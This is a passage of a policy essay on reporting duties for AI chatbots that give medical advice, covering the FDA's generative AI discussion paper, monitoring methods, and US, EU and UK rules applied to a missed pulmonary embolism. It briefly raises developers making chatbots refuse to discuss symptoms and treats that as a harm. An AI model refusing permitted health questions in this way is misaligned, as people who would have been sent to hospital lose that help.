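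The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. It has less experience with language models. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model to hold a conversation but follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A chatbot that gives free-form answers to any medical question is much harder to test than UpDoc.

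### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how it should regulate devices that use generative AI. The discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy, according to the agency's announcement. The announcement also does not settle whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

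The FDA's discussion paper covers only products that are medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper does not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, which is the first thing the developer of a general-purpose chatbot needs to know.

For products that are medical devices, the FDA is considering a risk scale with two dimensions: how far the software directs or takes action, from giving general information to acting without supervision, and how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong answer would be. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, reports that the FDA's paper puts advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom and advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain near the top, although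 both only give information.

Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) says that the FDA is considering harm from both under-triage and over-triage, and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive. It also notes that a conversation can start with general information and drift into instructions. By that standard, telling someone with a pulmonary embolism to wait would be high-risk advice even with a disclaimer.

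The paper asks 26 questions, several of them about monitoring after release. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three methods that the FDA is considering:

- **Repeating the tests.** The company would periodically rerun the tests that the product passed before release. This could reveal that an update had made the chatbot worse, but only on the kinds of case in the tests.
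- **Reading real conversations.** Clinicians would review a sample of what users asked and what the product answered. A small random sample would seldom include a missed emergency.
- **Watching for drift.** The company would look for declining performance as its users, data or underlying model changed. It might not notice a failure that had been there from the start.

None of these methods establishes what happened to the patient.

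In other questions, the FDA asks whether AI systems could do some of the monitoring (question 20) and how companies should handle changes another developer makes to the underlying model (question 24). It also asks how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency's outside advisers had earlier suggested regular reviews of chat transcripts and a central database of errors, RAPS reported.

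In Question 18, the most consequential, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release if the company monitors the product more closely afterwards. It asks because it is concerned that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for traditional software testing, a concern Eglovitch (2026) quotes in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

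Innolitics, a consultancy that sells monitoring work, supports less testing before release in exchange for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before release captures only one version of the product, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. This is a good reason to monitor but a weaker reason to test less, because monitoring finds a failure only after it has reached patients and may miss a rare one. A company that wants to test less should have to show the lowest failure rate its monitoring could detect.

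Lenz (2026) thinks, in *Regulating a Moving Target*, that the monitoring proposals may require new legal powers. She also notes that earlier FDA guidance allowed data gathered after release to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

### Responses to the FDA

The American Medical Association wants FDA oversight of generative AI to depend on risk, so that it protects patients without blocking useful products. It also wants physicians to be full partners at every stage, including surveillance after release. Their involvement would help with grading transcripts, but they can't monitor conversations that a developer doesn't share.

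Groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The argument is even stronger for consumer chatbots, since often no clinician is involved until the patient reaches hospital.

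The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and AI model developers, broadly supports the two-dimensional scale. But in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device. It also opposes treating a product as riskier just because patients use it, and argues that the FDA should consider whether anything protects the patient between the output and the decision.

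The Chamber reasonably distinguishes a tool that gathers information for a future appointment from one that recommends changing a medicine immediately, but this distinction does not favour consumer chatbots. A chatbot that tells someone with an embolism to stay at home is more like the second tool, because no professional sees the advice before the patient acts on it.

The FDA had received more than 500 comments by early November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, and Reuter (*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026) reported that the agency planned to develop a policy. Developing one could take years. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

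### One embolism under eight sets of rules

A single case helps show how these laws differ. Suppose a woman tells a general-purpose chatbot that her calf hurts and she is short of breath, and it advises her to see a doctor next week. She collapses the next morning, and doctors find a pulmonary embolism. She survives, and two weeks later she sends the developer the transcript and her hospital records.

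| Rules, if she lives there | Must anyone report her injury? | Who reports, to whom and by when |
|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Only if the chatbot is a device | Manufacturer to the FDA, normally within 30 days |
| California's SB 53 | No | – |
| California's SB 243 | No | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | – |
| EU device rules | Only if the chatbot is a device | Manufacturer to a national authority, within 10 or 15 days |
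| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Only if its provider intends it for emergency triage, and not before December 2027 | Provider to a national authority, within 15 days |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | Probably | Model provider to the EU's AI Office, within 15 days under the code of practice |
| UK device rules | Only if the chatbot is a device | Manufacturer to the MHRA, within 10 or 15 days |

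All the deadlines in the table start when the company learns of the injury, so they might never start if the woman didn't write to the developer.

**California's SB 53** took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most computationally intensive AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident in which a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

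Bad medical advice is not on the list of reportable incidents, however many people it harms. In the earlier illustration, ChatGPT missed about 3,000 emergencies a week. If one in ten of those led to injury, 300 people would be hurt each week, and none of the injuries would have to be reported.

**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, a shorter deadline than California's. The shorter deadline would not help the woman with the embolism, because the amended act's definitions closely follow California's.

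**California's SB 243** covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes products used only for customer service, productivity and similar purposes. A general-purpose chatbot that people confide in might meet the definition, but the reporting duty is about suicide. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

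Even for suicide, this is a poor measure of missed emergencies, because it counts the referrals a chatbot made but not the users who needed one. If two chatbots each had 1,000 users at risk, and one referred 900 of them while the other referred 500, their reports would list 900 and 500 referrals. A reader could not tell whether the second chatbot had missed more people or had fewer users in crisis.

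**The EU AI Act's high-risk rules** seem relevant to these harms, but they may not cover every chatbot that gives health guidance. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, including a death or serious harm to someone's health that the system caused directly or indirectly. They normally have 15 days to report, or 10 if someone died. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

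However, the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents, so a developer that says its chatbot is not for emergencies can argue that it is not a triage system. The duties also don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, from the National Law Review (2026), reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Injury reports for medical devices would still follow the device rules.

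**The EU's rules for general-purpose models** apply even to models with no medical purpose. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. These deadlines apply when a developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the code, but Meta declined.

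On a plain reading, the developer would have to report the embolism once the woman had sent her transcript and records. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to "a person's health", though a company might object that rules about systemic risk were never meant to cover one patient's injury. Under the code, companies should also look for incidents in sources such as news reports and research papers, and make it easier for users to report them. The code does not require companies to follow up with users who were told to wait. A health chatbot built on a smaller model could fall outside these rules altogether.

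**The UK** relies mainly on its device rules. In a 2023 blog post, the MHRA wrote that language models with only general purposes and no claims of medical use were unlikely to be medical devices, but that models a company develops, adapts or promotes for medical purposes probably would be. Since June 2025, device makers in Great Britain have had 15 days to report most serious incidents and 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health.

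Some newer laws and bills address AI that gives health advice, but they focus on how the AI is presented. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bans AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Illinois has restricted the use of AI in therapy since 2025. New York's Senate Bill 7263 would let people sue over chatbots that give advice reserved for licensed professionals. None of the three would require a developer to report the embolism, although a lawsuit could reveal it.

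### Should the duty depend on actual use?

The main argument for basing the duty on how people use a chatbot is that companies write their own disclaimers, which do not change what people ask. Two chatbots could give the same dangerous answer to the same number of people, yet their developers could have different legal duties because one advertised its product for triage. The current rule also favours companies that say less, because a developer that tested its chatbot thoroughly for emergencies and promoted the results would be more likely to be classed as a device maker than one that did neither.

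A use-based rule would also have some precedent. The US test already lets regulators consider a use that the company knows about. Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots covers products that "a reasonable person would believe" can provide therapy, as well as those that companies present that way. The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply based on what a model can do, whatever its developer says it is for.

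One objection is that the duty could extend to almost every source people use to look up symptoms, including search engines, online forums and encyclopaedias, whose publishers are not expected to report harm to readers. Lawmakers could limit the duty to products that give individual advice and have many health users. An encyclopaedia gives every reader the same article, whereas the chatbot answered a woman who had described her own calf pain and breathlessness. AI-written search summaries would be harder to classify, because they can respond to a personal question without any conversation.

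Developers might also respond by making their chatbots refuse to discuss symptoms. This is a serious concern because those chatbots could no longer send people to hospital who would otherwise have waited. The risk depends on how burdensome the duty is. Reporting known injuries is far less expensive than obtaining approval before release, and lawmakers could require reporting without requiring approval. The Chamber's warning about abrupt category lines still applies, since a company just below a user threshold would have a reason to stay below it.

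A third objection is that a use-based rule would cover more companies but produce few reports if, like the device rules, it required them to report only the injuries they knew about. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require some active surveillance, such as having clinicians read a random sample of health conversations, which would expose more of what users say in private.

Fear of lawsuits could discourage reporting as well as publication. The FDA's rule that a report is not an admission reduces this problem, but a lawyer can still ask what the company did after receiving a report.

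On balance, a duty to report serious injuries is better based on how people use a chatbot than on its developer's stated intent. Developers have the transcripts even if they disclaim medical use, and they can report injuries without withdrawing the product. The case for requiring every widely used chatbot to pass a medical-device review before release is much weaker, since review could delay updates that fix dangerous answers. In the US, Congress would probably have to create a separate reporting duty, because the FDA's existing reporting rules depend on a product being a medical device, and the agency would first have to prove that the developer intended the chatbot for medical use.
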